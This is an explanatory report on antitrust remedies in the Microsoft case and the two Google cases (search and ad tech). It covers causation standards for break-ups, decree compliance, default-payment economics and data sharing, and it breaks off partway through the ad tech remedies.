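In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), seven judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. But they reversed Jackson's finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers. They also sent back the claim that it had illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows for review under a more demanding standard.

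The judges gave three reasons for vacating the break-up. Jackson should have held a hearing, because disputed predictions count as disputed facts. He hadn't explained how the split would achieve the aims of an antitrust remedy. And he had designed it for three violations, but they upheld only one. The judges also took him off the case for giving secret interviews to reporters, though they found no evidence of actual bias.

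The appeals court left open the possibility of a break-up. It told the new trial judge to reconsider the break-up after a proper hearing, and to ask whether a company that had grown as a single unit could be divided. It also told the judge to look closely at whether Microsoft's anticompetitive conduct had caused its dominance.

### The causation test

The D.C. Circuit applied two different standards to the question of how far the illegal acts explained the monopoly.

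Liability requires only that the conduct "reasonably appear[s] capable" of contributing significantly to the monopoly. The judges themselves called this test "rather edentulous", or toothless, but they had good reason to accept it. Microsoft had attacked Navigator and Java so early that nobody could know what they would have become. If the government had to prove that such products would have succeeded, monopolists would have an incentive to attack even earlier.

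The standard for a break-up is higher. Before imposing a structural remedy meant to end a monopoly, a court needs "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the firm's market power. Without that evidence, it should only ban the conduct. The judges took this wording from a leading antitrust treatise by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp.

The two standards can give different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that Navigator and Java would have had a 20% chance of ending the Windows monopoly if Microsoft had left them alone. Destroying that chance harms competition, so Microsoft is liable. But Microsoft would have had an 80% chance of keeping its monopoly lawfully, so a remedy that ends the monopoly would probably go beyond undoing the violation. If Navigator and Java had had a 70% chance of success, ending the monopoly would look much more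 like restoring what the violation destroyed.

The judges didn't express the test in percentages or say how clear the evidence has to be, but they suggested that the case against Microsoft might not meet it. They had only inferred a causal connection, and Jackson had found insufficient evidence that Navigator and Java would already have created genuine competition without Microsoft's interference.

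One objection is that a monopolist can benefit from crushing a rival early, because there will be less evidence of what the rival could have achieved and a break-up will be harder to justify. The judges used this reasoning to keep the liability standard low but did not apply it to the remedy. In their defense, a mistaken break-up is much harder to reverse than a mistaken ban on certain contracts, and customers would suffer some of the harm. The judges also pointed out that private lawsuits for damages would still deter violations.

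It is also unclear how the test should apply to a vertical split. The treatise mainly covers remedies that eliminate a monopoly, and separating Office from Windows would have left the Windows monopoly in place, at least at first. The judges applied the test anyway without discussing the difference, and the judges in both Google cases later relied on the same test.

### The change of administration and the settlement

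The Clinton administration had brought the case and asked for the break-up. George W. Bush became president in January 2001, five months before the appeals ruling, and in September his Justice Department said it would no longer seek to split Microsoft. It reached a settlement in November.

The Justice Department said it dropped the break-up because of the appeals ruling and the need for prompt, certain relief. It estimated that a contested remedy would take at least two more years to become final. This explanation is believable, mainly because the states suing alongside the department also dropped the break-up, and they did not answer to the president. Even before a new judge was chosen, the Cato Institute's *Microsoft Decision*, a commentary by critics of the case, concluded from the ruling that a break-up would be hard to justify.

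The new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, also pushed for a settlement. According to a later Microsoft filing, she said on September 28 that it was "the optimum time" to settle. But the plaintiffs had already given up on the break-up by then, so her pressure can't explain that decision.

Politics may have had more influence on the terms of the settlement. Jackson's temporary rules would have made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without its own middleware, while the settlement only let users and PC makers hide that middleware. The appeals court had upheld the finding that Microsoft broke the law by making Internet Explorer impossible to remove, so the department still had grounds to ask for more. Nine states and the District of Columbia refused to sign and asked for stricter rules, including a similar requirement to offer Windows without the middleware.

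On the other hand, the Justice Department had lost part of its case, and any settlement involves concessions. Its official explanation mentions no political instructions, but the department would have been unlikely to disclose them there. Nobody knows whether a different administration would have held out for stricter rules.

Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement in November 2002 and gave the holdout states a nearly identical judgment. The appeals court upheld both in 2004. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee judged the result a reasonable balance between preventing illegal conduct and letting Microsoft compete, though Microsoft had offered Schmalensee as a witness against the break-up.

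### What the decree required

The Justice Department's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment* starts with PC makers, because most people got Windows with a new computer. Microsoft could not retaliate against a PC maker for shipping rival software or a second operating system. It had to license Windows to the 20 largest PC makers on uniform terms with a published price schedule, and it could offer volume discounts if they followed objective criteria. These rules made retaliation easier to detect, since Microsoft could no longer quietly charge a PC maker more for shipping rival products.

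PC makers could also put rival middleware on the desktop and have it start automatically whenever Microsoft's equivalent would have. Users and PC makers could hide Microsoft's middleware and choose a rival product as the default. Windows could not undo a PC maker's arrangement of icons without prompting the user, and it had to wait 14 days before doing so. But Microsoft's code stayed on the machine, and Windows could still open Microsoft's product in some situations, for example if the rival product lacked a function needed for valid technical reasons. The right to be chosen as a default covered only products with at least a million copies distributed in the United States during the previous year, which excluded most start-ups.

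A second group of terms barred Microsoft from retaliating against software or hardware developers that supported its rivals. These terms also barred it from rewarding companies for using or promoting its platform software exclusively, with exceptions such as genuine joint ventures.

The decree also required Microsoft to share technical information. Programs use interfaces to have Windows perform tasks, such as displaying text on a screen. Microsoft had to publish every interface that its own middleware used, so that Internet Explorer, for instance, couldn't rely on functions hidden from rival browsers. Microsoft also had to license the communications protocols that Windows computers used to exchange messages with its servers. It could withhold details such as encryption keys if releasing them would endanger the security of particular installations.

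A technical committee of three software experts monitored compliance. The plaintiffs and Microsoft each nominated one member, and those two nominated the third. The committee had offices on Microsoft's campus, at Microsoft's expense, and could read its source code, interview its employees and investigate complaints. But it could not enforce the decree. Only the plaintiffs could go to court, and they could use the committee's findings as leads but not as evidence.

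Most of these terms were supposed to last five years. A court could extend them by up to two years if Microsoft willfully and systematically violated them.

### The trouble with the protocols

The protocol rule was by far the hardest to carry out. *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (Page and Childers, 2009) reconstructs its history from the status reports that the two sides filed with the court. Page and Childers criticize the rule because the government had never proved that Microsoft illegally withheld protocols. Kollar-Kotelly acknowledged that the rule went beyond the violations but defended it as "forward-looking". Programs were moving from PCs to servers, and she didn't want the decree to become obsolete before it could work. If rival servers could communicate with Windows as well as Microsoft's own servers did, one of them might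 host software that threatened Windows as Netscape's Navigator browser had.

Microsoft had never formally documented these protocols, even for its own staff, so its engineers had to work many of them out from the Windows source code. The company released a first license and 5,000 pages of documentation in August 2002. Everyone involved expected complete documentation by February 2003.

The committee's engineers tested the documentation by building a working prototype of each protocol from it, and they reported every problem they found. By the spring of 2006, so many problems were unresolved that Microsoft decided to rewrite much of the documentation. The two sides agreed to extend the protocol rule by at least two years. The rewritten documentation ran to more than 25,000 pages, but in January 2008 it still had more than 900 unresolved problems.

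That month, Kollar-Kotelly extended nearly all of the decree's other terms until November 2009. Some of the states had asked for the extension, and the federal government had opposed it. She praised Microsoft's cooperation and did not find willful and systematic violations, but she called the delay "inexcusable". In April 2009 the parties agreed to another extension, and the decree expired on May 12, 2011.

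Kollar-Kotelly blamed the delay on Microsoft's failure to commit enough resources, and the staffing figures support her. The number of people working at least partly on compliance rose from ten in July 2003 to 83 in March 2006, 210 in May 2006 and 630 by January 2008. The rewrite moved much faster once the additional staff were in place.

Page and Childers respond that the standard was unrealistic. A commercial software company sets a release date and concentrates on the problems that matter to customers, whereas the committee could keep finding problems indefinitely at Microsoft's expense. By their account, a status report from June 2008 listed only twelve unresolved problems that licensees had identified. They prefer the approach of the European Commission, which, under a similar order, accepted documentation that was good enough for a software project to rely on, as long as Microsoft kept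 fixing errors. This seems a better standard, but it doesn't excuse the first four years, when the Microsoft executive in charge concluded that the company's process wasn't working.

The bigger disappointment was how few companies wanted the protocols. Four had signed licenses by July 2003 and 47 by February 2008, although Microsoft had cut the price repeatedly and stopped charging royalties in 2006. Only 16 of the 47 were making products. Six had licenses for general-purpose servers, the kind most likely to support a rival to Windows, but none of the six had released one.

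Page and Childers conclude that most developers didn't need the protocols because they could use industry-standard ones or add their own software to the PC. This is probably right, although the delay may have pushed some companies toward those alternatives. The number of licenses also became less informative after Microsoft put the documentation online for free in 2008. By June of that year, people had downloaded parts of it more than 146,000 times. Samba, a project whose software imitates Microsoft's servers, obtained a license after Microsoft lost a court case in Europe, so the information had some value to an important rival. Still, Economides and Lianos report that Europe's order also led to only limited entry in servers.

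### Did the decree make room for Google?

The Justice Department declared the decree a success in *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011). It said that nearly every market for desktop middleware had become more competitive, and that the decree had helped create the conditions for cloud services and mobile devices to challenge Windows. But the department was assessing its own work, and it gave no figures.

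The argument is plausible, particularly for browsers. Without the decree, Microsoft could have paid PC makers to keep Mozilla's Firefox or Google's Chrome off new computers. In Google's early years, most people reached its search engine through Internet Explorer, and Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine. The decree didn't mention search, so any protection for Google probably came from the rules on browsers and from Microsoft's fear of another lawsuit.

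The competing explanation is that new technology, rather than the decree, exposed Microsoft to competition. Windows still ran on roughly nine in ten of the world's PCs in 2011, but its most important rivals had bypassed it. Page and Childers argue that Apple and the web had made the decree outdated by 2008. People could run powerful programs on distant servers from any modern browser, and Apple's computers now used Intel chips and competed directly with Windows. Microsoft made a similar argument about the web in court. The decree covered only desktop Windows, and smartphones didn't need Windows programs.

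These explanations are partly compatible. Web programs need a browser, and in the 1990s Microsoft had shown that it was willing to sabotage one. The decree could have kept browsers open to web programs while other companies invented those programs. The high market share of Windows does not prove that the decree failed, because the decree was meant only to restore the threat from middleware.

The best evidence that the decree worked would be internal Microsoft records showing that managers dropped plans to block Google or Firefox because of it. The department's 2011 statement cites no such records. It would also help to know how people got rival browsers, because the rules for PC makers deserve more credit if people found them on new computers than if they downloaded them.

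Another test is to compare products that the decree covered with products that it didn't. The decree covered browsers and media players, and the International Business Times' *U.S. antitrust saga for Microsoft expires today* reported that Internet Explorer faced stiff competition by 2011 and that Apple's iTunes had beaten Windows Media Player. But the decree didn't cover search, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, trailed Google. This suggests that Microsoft could lose to a strong rival even without specific protection for that rival, unless general caution was holding it back in search too.

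Comparing countries is less useful because Microsoft sold much the same Windows everywhere. Europe went further on media players by requiring a version of Windows without one, but Economides and Lianos describe that version as a commercial failure, and iTunes evidently didn't need it to succeed.

This evidence is much weaker than the patent studies of the two AT&T decrees. It suggests that the Microsoft decree helped somewhat to keep PC makers open to rival browsers, but that the protocol program, which Kollar-Kotelly had called the cornerstone of the remedy, achieved very little. The effect of Microsoft's caution could have been anything from trivial to decisive.

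The break-up might have helped rival operating systems more, because an independent applications company could have sold Office for Linux without having Windows sales to protect. But the Justice Department estimated that the case would take two more years in court, so even a successful split would probably not have happened before 2004, the year Firefox came out and three years before the first iPhone.

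## Why did the court in the Google search case refuse a break-up?

Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser mainly because he couldn't attribute enough of Google's dominance in search to its illegal contracts. He also let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, which may matter more for competition than the decision on Chrome.

### How Google kept its monopoly

Many people use whichever search engine comes with their phone or browser. For more than a decade, Google's contracts made it the default on most phones and browsers. Its partners included the browser developers Apple and Mozilla, the phone makers Samsung and Motorola, and the wireless carriers Verizon and AT&T, according to the California Lawyers Association. Google paid them a share of its search ad revenue, which came to more than $26 billion in 2021.

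In August 2024 Mehta ruled that the contracts were exclusive and that Google had illegally used them to maintain two monopolies, in general search and in the text ads that resemble search results. His September 2025 ruling on the remedy, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), summarizes the evidence. About half of all US searches went through defaults that the contracts covered. Another 20% came from user-downloaded copies of Chrome, where Google is also the default. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and to nearly 95% on mobile devices.

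The default contracts brought Google more searches, and each search added to its data on which results and ads people clicked. Google used the data to improve its results and ads, earned more from ads, and spent some of the money on the next round of contracts. Its ad revenue grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021. Rivals had far less data. In one week's sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Microsoft's Bing.

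### What the government asked for

The Justice Department and the states wanted Google to sell Chrome immediately, along with Chromium, the open-source software that Chrome and several other browsers are built on. Google couldn't have released another browser without the court's permission while the decree was in force. If the government could show after five years that competition hadn't substantially increased, Google would also have had to sell Android, its mobile operating system, unless it proved that owning Android hadn't contributed significantly to the problem.

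The government also asked for a ban on nearly all search-related payments to distributors, and for rules requiring Google to share its data and search results with rivals. Google proposed little more than ending the exclusive terms. Mehta accepted Google's proposal as a start, but thought distributors would mostly keep choosing Google even if they were free to leave, because its illegal contracts had helped make it the best search engine. He therefore granted some of the government's other requests in a narrower form.

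| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Refused |
| Possible later sale of Android | Refused |
| Ban on payments to distributors | Refused for now, but contracts can't be exclusive or last more than a year |
| Regular copies of search-index data | One copy, with less data |
| Data on how users interact with results | Two datasets, at least twice each |
| Data on ads | Refused |
| Ten years of Google's search results, at marginal cost | Five years, at commercial prices and with a cap on use |
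| Screens that ask users to choose a search engine | Refused |

Google must also disclose important changes to its ad auctions, so that it can't raise prices by secretly adjusting them. Mehta rejected proposed bans on retaliation and on circumventing the order because they were too vague, and found no basis in the case for a ban on self-preferencing. The decree lasts six years.

### Why Google kept Chrome and Android

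A fifth of US searches go through Chrome, which sends them to Google by default. The government argued that if Google had to sell Chrome, an independent owner could offer that default to another search engine.

Mehta applied the test from the Microsoft case, which requires clearer evidence of causation for a break-up than for a finding of liability. He had found a strong inference that the exclusive contracts contributed significantly to Google's monopoly. But he also found that Google had the best search engine, had innovated consistently and had invested in skilled engineers, while Microsoft had been slow to move into mobile search. After two trials, he couldn't find that Google's dominance was "sufficiently attributable to its illegal conduct to justify divestiture".

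Google's market share is consistent with Mehta's caution. Google already had 80% of searches in 2009, before the period in which he found it had illegally maintained its monopoly. But its share might have fallen after 2009 if rivals had been able to compete for defaults, so the later nine-point increase isn't a good measure of the contracts' effect.

Treating quality as a separate, lawful cause is also a problem, because some of Google's quality came from data it collected through the illegal contracts. Mehta acknowledged this, but he still had to distinguish the effects of exclusion from those of a better product. This gets harder the longer a firm excludes its rivals, because more of the advantage it gains from exclusion ends up in the product. A longer period of illegal conduct could therefore make a monopolist safer from a break-up.

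Mehta's other main reason, which is more convincing, was that Google hadn't used its ownership of Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints. The government had never alleged that Google broke the law by choosing its own search engine for Chrome. The government also hadn't shown that conduct remedies would fail without a sale of Chrome. Mehta expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky" because Chrome depends on Google's staff and systems.

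Much of the Chrome sale's effect also depended on the payment ban. If Google could still pay for defaults, Chrome's new owner would have had the same reason as Apple to sell the default to Google, which could still have been the highest bidder. A sale might still have helped, since an independent owner could have held an auction every year or promoted a chatbot instead.

### Why the payments continued

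Mehta agreed that a payment ban could open the market. Distributors would have to seek revenue from Google's rivals, and Apple might build its own search engine. He refused the ban because it could harm the companies that receive the payments.

Suppose, for illustration, that a small browser's searches are worth $100 million a year to Google when Google is the default. If a rival becomes the default, users switch back to Google for 40% of the searches, and the rival earns half as much as Google would on each of the rest. Google still makes $40 million without the default, so the default is worth $60 million to Google and $30 million to the rival. Google can therefore win the default by paying slightly more than $30 million.

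If a court bans Google from paying, the browser's developer can keep Google and receive nothing, which saves Google $30 million. Or it can switch to the rival, which no longer has to bid against Google and might offer only $10 million. The developer loses at least $20 million either way, and the browser's users may get worse results.

Mehta feared that such losses would leave small browser developers unable to compete, make phones more expensive, and lead Android phone makers to invest less in the United States. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that losing the revenue would affect Apple's ability to create new products. Mehta couldn't say that any particular harm would occur, but he thought the risk was "far from small".

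This argument is much stronger for small browsers than for Apple, which has plenty of other income and an obvious interest in keeping the payments. A narrower ban might have spared the small browsers. Mehta explained in a second opinion that December that he hadn't considered a partial ban because he had no evidence on how one would work.

Critics reply that the ruling leaves Google's main advantage intact. The states say in a brief, quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Mehta himself had acknowledged that distributors would have an incentive to stay with Google because it could pay more, and that the payments could weaken his other remedies.

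The example supports the critics. One-year contracts let the rival bid more often, but they don't change how much either company can afford to bid. If the rival's results improve and users take only 20% of their searches back to Google, the default is worth $80 million to Google and $40 million to the rival, so Google can still bid more. The rival can't outbid Google until it earns as much per search. Google must supply rivals with text ads on its usual commercial terms, which should raise their revenue, but Google will presumably keep a share.

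The example is too pessimistic in some ways. A rival might bid more than a default is currently worth to gain users and data, and a browser might accept less money for a product its users like better. Mehta was counting on well-funded companies with a new kind of product to make such bids.

### How generative AI affected the ruling

No witness at the 2023 liability trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedy hearing in 2025, Mehta had evidence that tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

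This evidence made Mehta more willing to let the payments continue. At the first trial, Microsoft's chief executive had called internet search the "biggest no fly zone" for investors in Silicon Valley, but AI companies were now raising hundreds of billions of dollars. Mehta hoped that they could compete for distribution if they built better products, and he didn't want to put Google at a disadvantage against them.

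Google also trailed OpenAI in chatbots. In March 2025, it estimated that people sent 1.2 billion queries a day to OpenAI's ChatGPT and about 140 million to its own Gemini app.

But the threat was uncertain, even on Mehta's own findings. Chatbots hadn't yet taken many commercial searches, which earn search engines their money, and US searches on Google had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it added AI-written summaries to its results. Mehta was therefore relying on a forecast, but he said he was prepared to revisit the payment ban, or a milder measure, if competition wasn't substantially restored.

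Generative AI was also a reason to broaden the order, because Mehta didn't want Google to repeat in chatbots what it had done in search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta entered on December 5, applies the contract rules to Google's AI products too. Google can pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but it can't require the phone maker to reject ChatGPT in return, and the contract can't last more than a year.

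Google proposed looser rules for its AI products, which would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to a phone maker that didn't also install Gemini. Its lawyers argued that Gemini had no monopoly and that the case had never been about AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the proposal as self-defeating. Remedies can cover conduct of the same type as the violation, and the Microsoft decree had also covered new technologies.

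The government's definition of an AI product, by contrast, was too broad, since it would have included AI features in Gmail and Google Photos. Mehta limited the rules to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. This covers Gemini and should also cover any similar product that Google later releases under another name.

IBM's 1956 decree is a reason for caution, since it also covered a newer technology, computers, which IBM went on to dominate. But Google faces stronger competition in AI than IBM did in its early years in computers, so it may be easier for the rules to prevent Google from dominating AI.

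### How the data sharing should work

The data-sharing rules are the main attempt to take away what Google gained from its illegal contracts. Only a "Qualified Competitor" can get the data. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, agree to regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete either in search or search text ads, or against the companies in those markets. The last option makes AI companies eligible. The government decides who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee, and reviews each company every year.

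Google proposed the annual review. Its lawyers warned that a company could qualify, take the data and then drop its plans to compete. The government called the review unnecessary red tape, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia thought that an audit, without the review, would come too late to prevent this harm. The court expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble with the review.

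A company that qualifies gets two kinds of data at marginal cost, meaning what it costs Google to collect and supply them. The first is a snapshot of Google's search index, its database of web pages. For each page, the snapshot shows:

- its address and any duplicates;
- when Google first saw it and last visited it;
- a spam score;
- a flag for the type of device.

The rival can use the snapshot to find pages, but the snapshot doesn't include the pages themselves, so the rival still has to visit them and build its own index.

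The second kind is data on how people use search results. One dataset, Glue, is a huge log of searches that records what people clicked and hovered over. The other contains the searches and clicks that Google uses to train a ranking model called RankEmbed. Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms or the scores its paid raters give search results.

These data should help most with rare searches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year search for a replacement part for an old dishwasher. About 890 use Google, in line with its 2020 market share. A small search engine might get only five of the others, which isn't enough to learn which page has the part. Google has a record of what hundreds of people clicked. Witnesses told Mehta that a new company could fairly quickly build an index that answers 80% of searches, but that the remaining 20% were much harder.

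While it builds that index, the rival can show its users Google's results (syndication) for up to 40% of its searches in the first year, a cap that then declines over five years. The government wanted Google to supply the results at marginal cost. Brave, a small company with its own index, objected that such a low price would attract firms that merely relabeled Google's results, and would undercut Brave's business of selling its own results. Mehta agreed and required only that Google offer rivals terms as good as those it gives other customers.

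Google's economic expert, Kevin Murphy, argued that forced sharing would reduce Google's incentive to innovate, because its rivals would get some of the benefit. The government's expert, Tasneem Chipty, replied that stronger rivals would push Google to keep improving. Mehta mostly sided with Chipty, but he excluded data that came largely from Google's engineering, which leaves too little for a rival to copy Google's search engine.

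Privacy is the hardest part of requiring Google to share data with rivals. The government, advised by the technical committee, decides which safeguards Google must apply before sharing any user data, and Google then has up to six months to build them. The court also requires a license that bars rivals from selling the data or using it for anything except search, search ads and AI products.

These safeguards could make the data less useful. A rare search is more likely than a common one to reveal who typed it, for example because it contains a name and a street. If Google removed every search that only a few people had made, it would protect their privacy but also remove many of the searches that rivals most need. The judgment leaves the number of data releases open, partly so that the court can see how useful the data still are after the safeguards are applied.

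### What has happened since the ruling

The final judgment set up a technical committee of five experts, two more than in the Microsoft case. The federal government, a second group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. As in the Microsoft case, the company pays for the committee, which can investigate but cannot enforce the judgment.

The judgment also left many details for later, including the privacy safeguards, the license terms and how quickly the cap on syndication should fall. By May 2026 the two sides were arguing over how much Google could see of what other companies told the committee. Google wanted to see everything the committee had considered, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) limited it to material the committee had relied on, because rivals might otherwise be afraid to talk. Google can see a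 rival's plan to compete only if it believes in good faith that it needs the plan to judge whether the rival should qualify.

Another dispute followed in October, when Google accused the government and the states of trying to impose unreasonable measures that went beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Such disputes were predictable because the judgment left so much open.

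It is too early to tell whether the remedy works. In September 2025 Mehta found that no rival had taken market share from Google since the liability trial and that no new search engine had entered the market. Some distribution deals had changed. Motorola, for instance, had agreed to install the AI search app Perplexity on new phones, though not on the home screen. These changes came before the order took effect, so at most they reflect the liability ruling and growing interest in AI.

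Changes in search shares during 2026 would also be weak evidence about the effect of data sharing. The court was still settling the committee's basic procedures in late May, and rivals can't receive the user data until the privacy safeguards are working. If Google's share fell before then, chatbots or the new contract rules would be more likely explanations.

### The appeals

Google appealed on January 16, 2026, and asked the district court to pause its ruling during the appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states appealed on February 3.

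Google wants the appeals court to throw out the liability ruling, which would also end the remedies. In a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google says it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square". It argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" Google because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most ad revenue.

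Mehta's findings support part of Google's argument. He called Google the industry's highest-quality search engine, and Cue told him that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers. The size of the payments doesn't refute the argument either, since in the browser example Google has to pay $30 million to outbid its rival even though 40% of searches would go to Google anyway.

But a company with the best product can still make illegal contracts. Mehta objected to terms that shut rivals out for years, and the liability record showed "no meaningful competitive rebidding" when the agreements came up for renewal. Rivals also had little reason to build a better alternative while Google had exclusive deals for the best ways to reach users. This weakens Google's argument that the government had no evidence of any distributor wanting a different default.

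The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, opposes the remedy in a brief supporting Google, summarized on its *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) page. It argues that a court can't make a firm share with its rivals without evidence that sharing will fix a specific violation. It also objects that the order reaches AI markets that were never part of the trial. Mehta had tied the data sharing to a specific finding that the contracts gave Google data its rivals couldn't match. His extension of the rules to AI seems more open to challenge, because the D.C. Circuit has said judges have less discretion over forward-looking terms.

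The government wants the appeals court to uphold the liability ruling but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). It also wants the district court to consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). A government win could therefore lead to more proceedings before Mehta rather than an immediate ban on these payments.

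The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court hadn't set a date by October 21, when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), marked "oral argument not yet scheduled".

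## Why did the court in the Google advertising case choose rules over a sale?

Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied two of its advertising products together, but she refused to make it sell either one. She expected rules to work as well with less disruption. Her practical objections to a sale have some merit, but most of them are objections to relying on a sale alone, and the government had asked for both a sale and rules.

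### How an ad reaches a webpage

When a reader opens an article on a newspaper's website, the site has a fraction of a second to fill its ad space. Software called a publisher ad server chooses which ad to show by comparing the ads the newspaper has sold directly with bids from outside advertisers. Google's ad server is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP).

The outside bids arrive through ad exchanges, which run an auction for each view of an ad. Google's exchange is called AdX. Advertisers bid through automated buying tools that estimate what each visitor is worth to them. Google's most popular buying tool is AdWords (now called Google Ads), and big advertisers use its other one, DV360. A bakery's ad can therefore go from AdWords to AdX to DFP and onto the newspaper's site without passing through another company.

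Google gave publishers a strong reason not to use other companies' ad servers. Its ad exchange, AdX, was the main route to advertisers who used AdWords, and it submitted live bids only to Google's own ad server, DFP. A newspaper that switched to a rival's ad server would have lost those bids. Lawyers call this tying, which means making customers take one product to get another.

### Who gained from the "last look"

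Google also ran DFP's auctions in ways that favored AdX. Under the first practice, known as "first look", DFP offered an ad space to AdX before it asked other exchanges for live bids. It compared AdX's bid with an estimate of what the others would pay, usually based on past averages. Suppose a rival exchange had paid $3 on average and AdX bid $3.10. AdX won, even if the rival had an advertiser who would have paid $6 to reach that particular reader. (All the prices in these examples are invented. In practice, advertisers usually pay per thousand views.)

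Publishers got around this with header bidding. They added code to their sites that requested bids from several exchanges before DFP ran its own auction. Many publishers and exchanges use Prebid, an open-source system for header bidding.

But DFP then passed the best of these bids to AdX as the price to beat. This "last look" let AdX bid after seeing what its rivals had offered. The table compares it with an auction in which no bidder sees the others' bids.

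| | Most that AdX's advertiser would pay | Best rival bid | Result with hidden bids | Result with last look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ad | $5.00 | $4.00 | AdX bids $4.50 and wins | AdX wins at $4.01 |
| Second ad | $4.20 | $4.00 | AdX bids $3.80 and loses | AdX wins at $4.01 |

On the first ad, last look costs the publisher 49 cents, and AdX's advertiser keeps the money. On the second, the publisher gains a cent, but the rival exchange loses a sale it would otherwise have won. AdX therefore wins more auctions and often pays less for them. Rivals can bid closer to their limit, which gives publishers some of the money back, but the rivals still lose whenever AdX's advertiser is willing to pay slightly more.

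Publishers could also defend themselves by setting a higher minimum price, or floor, for AdX than for other exchanges. With a floor of $4.50 for AdX, the first ad sells for $4.50 again. In 2019 Google gave up last look, but it also introduced "unified pricing rules", which stopped publishers from setting a higher floor for AdX than for its rivals. Publishers lost a way to bargain with AdX and to steer some of their sales elsewhere.

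### What the court found in 2025

In her liability ruling of April 17, 2025, Brinkema found that Google had illegally acquired and maintained monopolies in ad servers and ad exchanges for "open-web display" advertising, which covers display ads on ordinary websites but not search ads, social media, mobile apps or streaming television. She also found that tying Google's ad exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP, was illegal in its own right. *Untangling Google's Anticompetitive Tying* (Koran, 2025) quotes her as writing that Google had "willfully engaged in a series of anticompetitive acts". Koran was writing for the organization behind Prebid, which stood to gain from the case.

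Brinkema rejected Google's main defense, that a company has no general duty to deal with its rivals. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, she compared the case to *Aspen Skiing*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 1985 against a ski company that had stopped selling a joint ticket with a smaller competitor. Like that company, Google had given up short-run benefits to weaken its competitors in the long run.

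Brinkema dismissed the government's claim that Google had a third monopoly, in the advertiser ad networks that businesses use to buy display ads. AdWords therefore fell outside the monopolies she found, even though its advertisers made AdX so hard for publishers to give up.

In theory, the government had a better case for a sale here than in the search case. Judge Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome partly because Google hadn't used its ownership of Chrome to break the law. By contrast, Google had illegally tied AdX and DFP together. It had also acquired these monopolies illegally, rather than only maintaining them.

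### The two remedy plans

The government's final plan, the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), had three structural parts. Google would sell AdX to a government-approved buyer and stay out of the exchange business for about ten years. It would also separate the "final auction logic", the part of DFP that picks the winning ad and its price, and publish the code under an open-source license. An independent administrator would run the published version, and publishers could choose which version to use.

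Under the third part, a court-appointed monitor would decide whether Google also had to sell the rest of DFP. The monitor would make this decision two to four years after Google had finished the first two parts, which under the government's schedule meant roughly four and a half to six and a half years after the judgment.

The same plan contained a long list of conduct rules. AdX would have to bid through Prebid and rival ad servers within six months. Google would also pay half of its net revenue from AdX and DFP since the date of the liability ruling into an escrow account. The monitor could spend the money on running the open-source auction or on helping publishers switch ad servers.

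Google proposed to keep both products and open them to rivals. Its original package would have made AdX's live bids available to rival ad servers, ended unified pricing rules, and ruled out any return to first look or last look. Google said all this would be workable within a year. It later expanded the package, and the court's decision was closer to that version than to the government's plan.

| | Government | Google | Court |
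|---|---|---|---|
| AdX | Sell it | Keep it | Google keeps it |
| DFP's auction logic | Publish the code and hand control to an outsider | Give publishers data on how it works | Google must document how DFP picks a winner |
| Rest of DFP | Possible later sale | Keep it | Google keeps it |
| AdX bids through Prebid and rival ad servers | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Required, with the deadline in dispute |
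| Google's buying tools | Neither AdWords nor DV360 may favor Google's products | AdWords may not | AdWords may not |
| Length | 15 years | 6 years | 6 years |

Accounts of the case differ on how long the government wanted the remedy to last. In its filing, the government asked for ten years of supervision, during which most of the restrictions would apply. The judgment would end five years after that, so it would last fifteen years in total.

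### What Judge Brinkema ordered

Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals in a two-page order on September 2, 2026, and the court unsealed her 106-page opinion two weeks later. She called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*).

She accepted most of the conduct remedies that the two sides had proposed. The central ones require Google to connect its products to other companies' products:

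- AdX must submit live bids to rival ad servers and through Prebid, so a publisher can leave DFP without losing access to AdX.
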